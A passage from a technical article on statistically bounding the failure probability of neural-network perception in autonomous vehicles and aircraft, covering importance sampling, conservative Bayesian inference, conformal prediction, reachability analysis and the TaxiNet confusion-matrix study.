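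They advise designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. They cite British guidelines for nuclear plants that forbid assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing with 95% confidence that software fails no more often than that takes about 30,000 independent failure-free tests, which is quite feasible.

### Importance sampling: making failures frequent on purpose

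If failures are too rare to observe, a tester can run a version of the system in which they are common and correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. Let P be the probability of a run under the original model and Q its probability under the altered one. The tester draws N runs from the altered model and estimates the failure probability as

(1/N) · Σ P(run)/Q(run), summed over the runs that end in failure.

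*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an example that shows the need for importance sampling. An obstacle detector is right 99% of the time, processes 20 images a second and causes a crash only if it misses the obstacle for a whole second. If the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling with a 50% chance of a miss instead produces a run of 20 misses about once in a million attempts. Each such run gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴, and multiplying its frequency by this weight again gives 10⁻⁴⁰.

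Innes and Ramamoorthy's experiment simulates a car following another at 70 kilometres per hour, 15 metres behind, until the car in front brakes hard. The actual detector is YOLO, a neural network that finds objects in camera images, trained on real street photographs. In the simulation, a perception error model replaces YOLO. This small network takes 14 numbers, such as the obstacle's type, position and visibility, and returns the probability that YOLO would detect the obstacle. It is an approximation of the second form, a probability for each percept. They fitted it to YOLO's results on 37,498 obstacles.

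The altered model has to be chosen well. Innes and Ramamoorthy first trained it on 100 runs of the original model, then trained it in ten stages of 100 runs, each time shifting its detection probabilities towards those of the runs that came closest to a crash. The final model was nearly as accurate as the original at harmless distances and less accurate only where a missed detection is dangerous.

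| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection probability fixed at 50% | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned detection probabilities | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Including the 100 final runs in the table, the learned model needs 1,200 runs in total, which is a very large saving. However, nobody can check its answer by plain simulation, and the second row shows that a small standard error can be misleading. The estimate in that row has a standard error of less than a fifth of its value, yet it is 33 orders of magnitude below the learned estimate. Nearly all of its crashes were of kinds that the original model would almost never produce, and none were of the likelier kinds, which make up most of the true probability. The learned estimate has a standard error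 of about three quarters of its value. It is somewhat reassuring that this estimate stayed within a factor of about three and a half when Innes and Ramamoorthy changed how they ranked near-crashes.

These results depend on the approximation being right. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume a well-calibrated error model, meaning that its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. They doubt that their 14 inputs capture everything that matters, since weather, time of day and reflections are missing. The model also multiplies the probabilities for successive images, which treats repeated misses as independent. If one car in a million had a paint pattern that YOLO never recognised, the crash probability would be at least 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times the estimate. The error model could still be well calibrated for single images, and 37,498 obstacles would probably not include such a car.

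A tester can also apply importance sampling to the environment, for instance by simulating fog more often than it occurs, and run the actual network on the images. This method doesn't depend on an error model, but it requires knowing how frequent fog really is, and it doesn't help with failures whose causes nobody has thought of.

### Prior evidence: starting from a justified belief

Engineers usually begin road tests with evidence from simulations, design reviews and perhaps proofs about parts of the system. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and nobody has grounds for one. When failures are rare, the arbitrary parts of that distribution can determine the conclusion.

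Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which no rate is credible. Many distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claimed bound b after the tests. For n miles without a failure, that worst case puts the probability θ at ε and all the remaining doubt at b, so the confidence is

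θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question, with a goal of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death to reach the target of 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in the classical calculation. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. In terms of odds, 90% confidence is 9 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1, so the first assessor's odds only have to roughly double, while the second's have to increase 171-fold.

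Even a strong prior belief reduces the testing needed by only a factor of four here. The same belief would cut the three million images needed for a one-in-a-million bound to about 750,000. No amount of failure-free driving can justify claiming a failure rate below the goal ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The method is also conservative when failures occur. If one death occurs, an assessor who was 90% confident needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, while a Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

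The calculation can also handle a new city or an updated car, such as one with a retrained perception network. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The 80% figure is so high because the assessor's strong belief was about the old version, and it applies to the new one only through a comparison that may be wrong.

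The actual car drives these miles, so they don't depend on an approximation. An approximation can still enter through the prior belief, if the 90% confidence comes from a proof that the car is safe with M. That proof covers the actual car only if the network conforms to M, so it can't justify more confidence than the evidence for conformance does. Zhao and colleagues instead have in mind confidence that comes from simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

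### Splitting the system into parts

If two detectors failed independently, their failure rates could be multiplied to find how often they fail together. Two detectors that each fail on one image in a thousand would then both fail on one in a million, and a few thousand tests of each would be enough to check the individual rates. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on every output. If each fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the failures aren't independent, the individual rates show only that the system's probability of failing during an hour of operation, at one input a second, is between zero and about 1%.

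It is risky to assume that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together so often that the data ruled out independence at the 99% level. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard for the next version too. This applies directly to cameras. Suppose two networks never fail in clear weather but each fail on 10% of images in fog, and 1% of images show fog. Each network then fails on one image in 1,000. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, they fail together on one image in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates predicts.

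Testing can't establish that programs fail independently at the low failure rates where independence would be useful. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, they would coincide about once in 10¹⁰ hours, but suppose they actually coincide once in 10⁷. A century of testing would probably show no coincidence, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of coinciding failures by a factor of about a thousand. Ruling out this error requires measuring joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

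Proving the car safe with M and testing conformance separately is a different kind of split, and it doesn't require independence. Littlewood and Strigini describe the general scheme, in which one estimates the probability that an assumption holds, here conformance, and counts every violation as a system failure. The conformance test must then show a failure rate as low as the one required of the whole system, so the last two rows of the image table apply in full.

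### What the standards ask for in 2026

Older safety standards differ on the value of such numbers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that aviation guidance gives no advice on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods don't deserve confidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also states that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

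The current documents for cars state their goal in words. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system failing to cope with low sun. Its goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it offers a framework for arguing that a vehicle achieves this. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A statistical bound is most useful for the unknown hazardous scenarios, since random tests can bound how often they occur without anyone having listed them. But the bound is only part of the argument, which must also connect non-conforming percepts with actual hazards. ISO is preparing a second edition, and its study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026.

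ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is more specific about machine learning. It describes properties of AI systems from which a manufacturer can build a "convincing safety assurance claim", again for the absence of unreasonable risk. A draft summary lists data quality and completeness among the document's topics, along with evidence from verification and validation. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026. It had planned a two-part version, but it dropped the proposal for the second part in March and lists the first as abandoned too, so the 2024 text remains in force for now.

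Aviation is further from a finished rule. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards check a program against its requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing "learning assurance" to fill this gap and set it out in a 2024 concept paper. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications address systems that assist people or work in a team with them. They don't yet cover systems that operate with little or no human intervention, which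 EASA places at a higher level and has explored in a later draft of the concept paper.

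## Does agreement on single images say anything about whole runs?

The tests so far check single images, but the safety claim is that the car stays in its lane throughout a run. A short calculation connects the two, though it requires far more images than the lane-keeping study collected and depends on an assumption that actual driving can easily violate.

### From one image to thirty steps

Let Eₜ be the event that the percept at step t lies outside M. If none of these events happens in a run of T steps, the containment argument holds throughout and the car stays safe, so an unsafe run needs at least one of them. If each has a probability of at most ε, the union bound gives

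P(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_T) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(E_T) ≤ T·ε.

The steps don't have to be independent, which is essential for camera images. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) proposes the union bound because errors within a run may be correlated in any way.

A three-second lane-keeping run has T = 30 steps. With 300 images and no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = 0.062, so the bound for the run, T·ε, is 1.86. This is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The zero-failure bound gives ε = 0.0076 from the same images, which lowers the bound for the run to 23%. Assuming independent failures would only lower it further to 21%, so most of the looseness comes from the small number of images.

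To lower the run's bound to 1%, ε has to be one in 3,000, which takes about 6,900 failure-free images in a cell at 90% confidence. But a run can cross several cells, and nobody knows in advance which ones. For the bound to hold in all 160 cells of the finest grid at once, each needs about 22,000 images, or 3.5 million in total. An hour of driving has 1,200 times as many steps as the three-second run, so it needs 1,200 times as many images.

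### Where the step-by-step bound fails

The calculation assumes that at each step of an actual run, the percept lies outside M with probability at most ε. A cell test bounds only the average failure rate over the whole cell and all six environments.

A moving car spends more time in some parts of a cell than in others. It steers until the perceived error is zero, so if the network's distance estimate is always three centimetres off, the car settles three centimetres from the centre. A failure rate of 0.76% allows a patch of the cell, 2.6 centimetres wide and half a degree across, in which every percept lies outside M. A car that settles in this patch receives only non-conforming percepts, even though the bound for the cell is true.

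Averaging over environments causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, all of a cell's misses came from six-lane roads at dawn. The network failed on 22% of those images, although the cell's average was below 4%. If the network's errors push the car into that cell only on such roads at dawn, the failure rate in that cell during actual runs is 22%, not the average.

How long an environment lasts also matters. Suppose a network fails on every image from one of six equally common environments and on no others. If the environment stays fixed during a run, as Hsieh and colleagues assume, one run in six consists entirely of non-conforming percepts. If it changes at random at every step, as in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, 99.6% of 30-step runs contain a non-conforming percept, but rarely many in a row. A car can often recover from one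 bad percept but may leave the road after thirty errors in the same direction. An image test gives a failure rate of one in six in both cases.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how much single-image tests miss. They took three networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles, and compared each network's average error on recorded simulator images with how far a simulated car strayed when the network steered it. Over more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, large errors on images always led to serious lane departures. But many departures came from networks whose image errors looked small, because small errors added up over time. The researchers also searched for driving conditions in which the image test would agree with the driving test, and found none where the probability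 of agreement was above 71%.

A conformance test is less vulnerable to this failure than an average error is, because the safety proof covers any sequence of errors that stay inside M, including many small ones in the same direction. The experiment is a good argument against judging a network by its average error, but it doesn't undermine the use of an approximation.

### Testing complete runs instead

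A tester can also test whole runs instead of single images. Each run starts from a random state in a random environment, and the tester records only whether the car left its lane. If 300 runs produce no violation, the zero-failure bound limits the probability of a violation per run to 0.76% at 90% confidence. This method doesn't require an approximation, an invariant or a proof. Bad percepts don't count as failures if the car recovers from them, and the correlation between images doesn't matter.

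The runs must be independent of one another, but the steps within a run need not be. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) meets this requirement by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for every run, then scoring the whole run as a pass or a failure.

Testing whole runs requires far fewer images than the image test. A 1% bound takes 230 violation-free runs of 30 steps, or 6,900 images. With the union bound, the image test needs that many for a single cell and 3.5 million for the grid.

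The exact bound from the previous section still applies when some runs fail. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) express it as a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution for the probability of a safe run after k failures in N runs. In their proof, they choose the error level after counting the failures, which isn't valid under the standard argument. The lower limits are still sound because they coincide with the Clopper-Pearson bound.

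The experiment simulates a car that overtakes another while a third approaches from the front. The simulation gives the car its exact state, so no camera is involved. The basic controller, which ignores the other two vehicles, crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. With five learned safety filters that could take over the controls, the figure fell to 4%. From two failures in 50 runs, we can conclude with 90% confidence only that the failure probability is at most 10.3%.

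### What the approximation still offers

A count of complete runs applies to only one controller, safety requirement, run length and distribution of starting states. If an engineer retunes the steering, the car visits different positions, so the old runs are no longer evidence about the new system.

Test images are easier to reuse. In the lane-keeping study, the discs don't depend on the test images, so an engineer with a new controller can compute new discs and recount how many stored percepts fall inside them, without recording anything new. The same applies to a stricter requirement or a new set of starting states inside the grid. But an engineer who tries ten controllers and keeps the one with the best count has to divide the allowed error probability by ten.

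The approximation also helps to explain the result. Hsieh and colleagues argue that assurance should include an explanation of why a system is safe that people can read and audit. Three hundred successful runs don't provide one, but the discs and heatmaps show an engineer where the network doesn't match the requirement, and so where to collect more training images.

For the reasons given above, the stored images can't provide the probability of a safe run. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that keep the approximation but treat each complete run, or each complete environment, as one sample.

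### Conformal prediction over whole runs

Most of these methods use conformal prediction. Suppose a tester records N runs and gives each a score, such as the largest perception error at any step. The tester sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new run's score is at or below this value with a probability of at least 1 − α.

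In an invented example, nine runs have largest errors of 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 21 centimetres. For α = 20%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the bound is the eighth smallest error, 12 centimetres. When a new run is added and all ten are ordered by largest error, the new run is equally likely to take any place. Its largest error exceeds 12 centimetres only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%. For α = 10%, the bound is 21 centimetres. For α = 5%, the rank rounds up to ten, but there are only nine scores, so the method gives no finite bound.

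The argument holds for any error distribution, provided the ten runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. Runs with independent random starts in the same conditions are exchangeable, but they may not be if the camera or climate changes.

The score is the largest error in the whole run, so the bound holds at all steps together. One could instead compute a bound for each step and combine them with the union bound, but this leaves each step only α/T of the error probability. For 90 steps and α = 5%, that is 0.056% per step, and the method needs at least 1,799 runs to give a finite bound.

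### Coverage on average and coverage for the data in hand

The 1 − α guarantee is an average over both the random choice of recorded runs and the random choice of the next run. Once a team has recorded its runs, its bound has a fixed coverage, meaning the probability that a new run respects the bound. This coverage may be lower than 1 − α.

Tabbara and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage as Beta(N + 1 − l, l), where l is (N + 1)α rounded down. With the nine runs above and α = 20%, the average coverage is 80%, but one team in ten would get less than 63%. With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, nine teams in ten would get at least 94.1%, so the distinction matters much less.

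A team that wants a guarantee for its own data has to calibrate for a lower error rate than the one it wants to guarantee. With 400 recorded cases, for example, it has to calibrate for about 11% to be 99% confident that its error rate is at most 15%. Like the precision bounds for single images, this guarantee includes two percentages.

### Calibrating for the worst viewpoint

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, use conformal prediction to address both problems that break the step-by-step bound. Their four-legged robot walks through rooms full of chairs, using a pre-trained network to draw boxes around obstacles. They treat each whole room as one data point. For each calibration room, they find the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow to contain every visible obstacle from every viewpoint. A standard conformal calculation then gives a margin that suffices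 in a new room with a chosen probability.

The margin covers the worst viewpoint in the room. Each room also gets a single score, so a room where the network errs at every step counts as one failure. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the robot's route. Engineers can combine the calibrated network with any planner that reliably avoids the boxes, reusing the same calibration data and still getting a probability for the whole run.

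Dixit and colleagues compared this worst-viewpoint calibration with one that averages over viewpoints. In 100 new simulated rooms, the averaged calibration missed obstacles more often than its guarantee allowed at every error level tested, while the worst-viewpoint calibration stayed within its guarantee at all of them. They then tested both on a physical robot in 30 arrangements of chairs, with a guaranteed safety rate of 85%. With the averaged calibration, which gave a margin of 2 centimetres, the robot hit a chair in half the trials. With the worst-viewpoint calibration, 90% of the trials were safe. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% rate, because three failures are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 21%.

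The drawback is the large margin, 73 centimetres on every side of a box. The robot could still move because it treated as blocked only the space that every view so far had marked as occupied, so the blocked area shrank as it walked. This works only if the obstacles stay still. "Every viewpoint" is also an idealisation, since Dixit and colleagues checked a fixed sample of positions that a planner might use.

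### Error bounds that depend on the state

If the network is poor in a few places and accurate elsewhere, a single margin for all positions is much wider than necessary in most places. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives each region of the state space its own margin and then computes which states the system can reach. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), covered only a simple benchmark, the mountain car.

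The method starts by recording complete runs with the actual network and controller and dividing the state space into boxes. A run's score in each box is its largest perception error there. Each box i receives a share αᵢ of the total error probability α, and conformal prediction at level 1 − αᵢ gives the box's margin ηᵢ. In the terms used here, the approximation M(x) is the correct percept plus or minus ηᵢ for every state x in box i.

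The union bound then runs over the boxes instead of the time steps. With probability at least 1 − Σαᵢ = 1 − α, no error exceeds its margin at any step of a new run. For example, if α = 5% is split equally among seven boxes and all 1,500 recorded runs pass through every box, each margin is the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores. Splitting α equally among 90 time steps instead would give no finite margin from the same runs.

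Geng and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to choose the boundaries between the boxes. It keeps a population of 1,000 candidate divisions, combines and randomly alters the better half, and repeats this 100 times. The search favors divisions with small margins, especially in regions where the system spends much of its time and at early steps, because early uncertainty grows as the run goes on. It can also give a difficult region a larger share of the error probability so that its margin shrinks. The search uses separate runs from those that later set the margins, which keeps fitting and testing apart.

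The next step is a deterministic calculation by a program called Verisig. It starts from the whole set of starting states and computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in one step if each percept is off by no more than its margin. It repeats this until the end of the run. If the errors in an actual run stay within the margins, its states stay within these sets. So if the sets don't touch a wall, the car avoids the walls with a probability of at least 95%. This is the containment argument again, except that the premise about the network now has a known minimum probability of holding for the whole run.

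In practice the number of sets grows very quickly. When a reachable set straddles a boundary between two boxes, or includes some states where the controller would steer left and others where it would steer right, the program has to follow each possibility separately. Geng and colleagues set a maximum number of branches. When the program exceeds this limit, it groups branches whose centres lie close together and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. The result is still valid, but the merged set includes some states that the car can't reach.

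### The mountain car and the racing car

The mountain car is a standard exercise in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels. Geng and colleagues blurred the images, which made its errors much larger in some positions than in others. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each and used 500 to find the boxes, 1,500 to set the margins and 2,000 to test the result.

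The one-tenth-scale racing car turns a corner between two walls. A network and a filter use the 21 distances in each LiDAR scan to estimate how far the car is from its intended path in position and heading. The controller then steers 15 degrees left or right. There were again 4,000 runs, each of 50 steps (five seconds), with 1,000 for the boxes, 1,000 for the margins and 2,000 for testing. Most of the errors occur near the corner.

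For comparison, Geng and colleagues used a method from *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which sets a separate margin for each time step. It avoids the union bound by multiplying each step's error by a weight and scoring the run by its largest weighted error. An optimisation on one set of runs chooses the weights, and a second set determines the margins. The method adapts well if the difficult moment always comes at the same time. But if one run reaches the corner at step 20 and another at step 25, it has to allow large errors at all the steps in between.

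In the table, the size of the reachable sets is their total width over all steps for the mountain car and their total area for the racing car. Smaller sets are better. Coverage is the share of test runs whose errors stayed within the margins, and the target is 95%. For the time-based method, the table gives the version with the smallest sets.

| System and method | Size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
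|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain car, 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Mountain car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For the mountain car, using seven regions makes the sets 21% smaller than the best time-based result but takes five times as much computing time. With only two or three regions, the time-based method gives smaller sets. Varying the shares between regions changed the size of the sets by less than 4%.

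Geng and colleagues claim significantly smaller sets in both studies, but their figures for the racing car don't support this. Of the twelve versions they tried, only one gives smaller sets than the best time-based result, and the difference is half a per cent. The state-based method does somewhat better in the wall study. With nine regions, its sets stay 20.95 centimetres from the wall, compared with at most 19.99 for the time-based method. It also covers more runs than guaranteed, probably because the union bound over regions is conservative, so smaller margins may be possible.

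Merging branches to keep at most 100 instead of 300 cut the calculation time from 213 hours to 109 and didn't change the racing car's verified distance from the wall. With 25 branches, the calculation took 49 hours, but the verified distance fell to 9 centimetres.

Several of the coverage figures for the mountain car are slightly below 95%, and the lowest state-based figure is 94.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it guarantees 95% coverage only on average over calibration sets, and the 2,000 test runs add some chance variation.

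Direct testing would support a much stronger claim from the same data. If none of the racing car's 2,000 test runs hit a wall, the zero-failure bound limits the collision probability to 0.15% at 95% confidence, whereas the reachable sets only limit it to 5%. A smaller α would lower the 5% limit, but with nine regions and 1,000 calibration runs, the method can't go below about 0.9%. The margins also can't be reused the way Dixit and colleagues' can, because they come from runs with one particular controller. Unlike the zero-failure bound, the reachable sets show where the car can be at each moment, how close it can come to the wall, and where a better network would help most.

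### Covering most runs is not finding every reachable state

A set that contains 95% of runs can still be far from a complete map of where the system can go, as Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*. Suppose a rare road marking makes 1% of a car's runs end in the opposite lane. A set that covers only the car's own lane still contains 99% of the runs. The runs it misses are rare, but they end far outside the set and are the ones that matter for safety. They note that conformal prediction has the same limitation, since it guarantees only that a set probably contains the next run.

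They then ask how many random runs it takes to find the whole reachable set, in the sense that no reachable state lies further than a distance r from the estimate and the estimate extends no further than r beyond the reachable set. The answer depends on the number n of quantities in the state, the size R of the starting set, the length T of the run, and a constant L that limits how fast neighbouring runs can move apart. With fewer than

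(e^(LT) · R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

runs, every possible method misses this accuracy with a probability above δ on at least one system of the kind they study.

For an accuracy of a tenth of R, a run in which neighbouring paths can separate by a factor of e (about 2.7), and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 210 runs for two state quantities, 39,000 for four and 1.3 billion for eight. Doubling the length of the run raises the figure for four quantities to 2.1 million. These are worst-case figures, and a particular system may need far fewer runs. But the result already assumes smooth dynamics, a starting set without thin spikes and a sampling rule that covers all of that set. Without such assumptions, a reachable region can be so improbable that no fixed number of runs is sure to find it.

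Their simulations of a robot arm show the same trend. Halving the error took about 12 times as many random runs with two joints (four state quantities) and about 65 times as many with four joints. Searching deliberately for extreme end states reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

Geng and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they know the dynamics, so they compute the reachable sets instead of estimating them from the end points of runs. The sets therefore contain every state the car can reach with errors inside the margins, however improbable. They use the samples only to determine the margins. Up to 5% of runs may contain an error beyond its margin, and for those runs the sets give no limit on where the car ends up.

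## How do measured error rates become a probability of safety?

Geng and colleagues obtained a probability for a whole run by recording whole runs. An engineer who has only single labelled images can instead calculate one from a table of probabilities, the second form of approximation. The result might be "the aircraft leaves the taxiway with a probability of 0.9%". This calculation requires more assumptions than counting complete runs, and the hardest to justify is that errors in successive images are independent.

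### A table from 11,108 images

In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used measured error rates to calculate a probability of safety for TaxiNet. TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, with average errors of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

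The study divides position into five cells. The centre cell extends 1.6 metres to either side of the line, the near-left and near-right cells continue to 4.8 metres, and the far-left and far-right cells to 8 metres. Heading has three cells: straight (up to about 11.7 degrees either way), left and right. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers in each cell. Engineers call such a table of counts a confusion matrix. The one for heading is:

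| True heading | Percept "straight" | Percept "left" | Percept "right" | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies its heading as "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035 = 67.5%, "left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 30.4% and "right" with probability 148/7,035 = 2.1%. The network recognises 95.7% of left headings but only 51.6% of right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position causes this difference.

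They built a second table for position in the same way. To keep the model small, they treated errors in position and heading as independent, although a joint table would be more precise.

### From the table to the taxiway's edge

The tables, the controller and the dynamics together form a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The model checker PRISM analyses this chain to compute the probability that the aircraft reaches an error state within a chosen number of moves.

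An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The calculation for three moves is short enough to do by hand with the transition probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues list in an extended version of the study. Nearly all of the risk lies on one path:

1. The aircraft is centred and straight, so the controller should do nothing. It turns right if the percept is "centre" and "left" (84.2% × 30.4%), or if the network places the aircraft left of the line and doesn't report a right heading (1.0% × 97.9%). Together this makes 26.6%. In this coarse model, one turn puts the aircraft in the near-right cell with a right heading.
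2. The controller should now turn left. It goes straight on instead if the percept is "centre" and "straight" (33.9% × 37.7%), or if the network recognises that the aircraft is right of the line but takes its heading for left (66.0% × 10.7%). With a rare third combination, this makes 19.9%. The aircraft moves to the far-right cell.
3. There the same mistake has a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

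The product of the three probabilities is 0.91%. The mirror-image path on the left adds less than 0.01%, because the network recognises left headings well. The same tables give a probability of 1.7% that the aircraft turns beyond 35 degrees within three moves.

PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second for horizons of up to 29 moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because other software splits the route into waypoints, and this system only steers from one waypoint to the next. The risk still accumulates over a route. If an aircraft starts each of ten three-move segments centred and straight, it has about a 9% chance of leaving the taxiway somewhere along the route.

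### Discarding suspicious images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for combinations of values inside the network that occurred only with errors of more than one metre or five degrees. When a new image produces such a combination, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejected images in a row, it hands over to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

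The guard rejects 1,983 of the 11,108 images, or 17.9%. New tables from the remaining images give these results:

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Correct position | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Turns beyond 35 degrees within three moves | 1.7% | 0.76% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the risk because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three wrong decisions, and the guard makes each one less likely. The probability of the first falls from 26.6% to 23.7%, the second from 19.9% to 14.9%, and the third from 17.2% to 11.1%.

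All these figures are point estimates, which treat the measured rates as exact. To account for the limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a program that computes a confidence interval for the final probability directly from the image counts. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals for three moves stay below 4% for leaving the taxiway and below 6% for turning too far, and they are narrower with the guard. FACT could not finish the calculation for more than three moves within two hours, so the risk calculated for 29 moves has no confidence interval.

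### Errors that the images never showed

One entry in the heading table is zero because the network did not output "right" for any of the 2,101 images from an aircraft that pointed left. The model therefore gives this error a probability of zero, but the zero-failure bound allows a rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence.

This error is serious because if an aircraft pointing left is read as pointing right, the controller will turn it further left, past the 35-degree limit. For an aircraft in the near-left cell with a left heading, the modelled risk of passing the limit is less than 1 in 10,000 per move. When the model includes the unseen error at a rate of 0.14%, the risk rises to almost 1 in 1,000.

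A confidence interval should account for this possibility, but Păsăreanu and colleagues removed the unseen errors from that analysis too, because including them made it too slow. In the one case where FACT could handle both versions, it took 141 seconds with the unseen errors and 6 seconds without, and the intervals barely differed. That comparison is weak evidence for other starting positions, because it covers only two moves from a centred start, where mistakes about headings to the right account for most of the risk.

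Their position table contains eight cases in which the network places the aircraft on the wrong side of the centre line, four in each direction, among 5,997 images from the near-left and near-right cells, although they say it makes no such "blatant" errors. The far-left and far-right cells contain no such cases, but with only 398 and 629 images, those results are compatible with error rates of up to 0.75% and 0.48%.

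Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the analysis as "average-case" and report that Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities. The tables are good enough for identifying trends. For example, they show that more training images with right headings would reduce the risk most. Boeing is retraining the network based on these results.

### Intervals for every cell

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace the point estimates with a model that provably doesn't understate the risk. Its example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop at least five metres before it. The percept is yes if the network detects the obstacle and no otherwise. After a yes, the controller applies no, light or full braking, depending on speed and distance. After a no, it doesn't brake at that step.

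They build the model in three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into cells.
2. Count the detections in each cell and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability, using the exact binomial method described earlier but with a limit on both sides. For an overall confidence of 1 − α with m cells, each interval gets an error probability of α/m, as in the joint bound for the lane-keeping cells.
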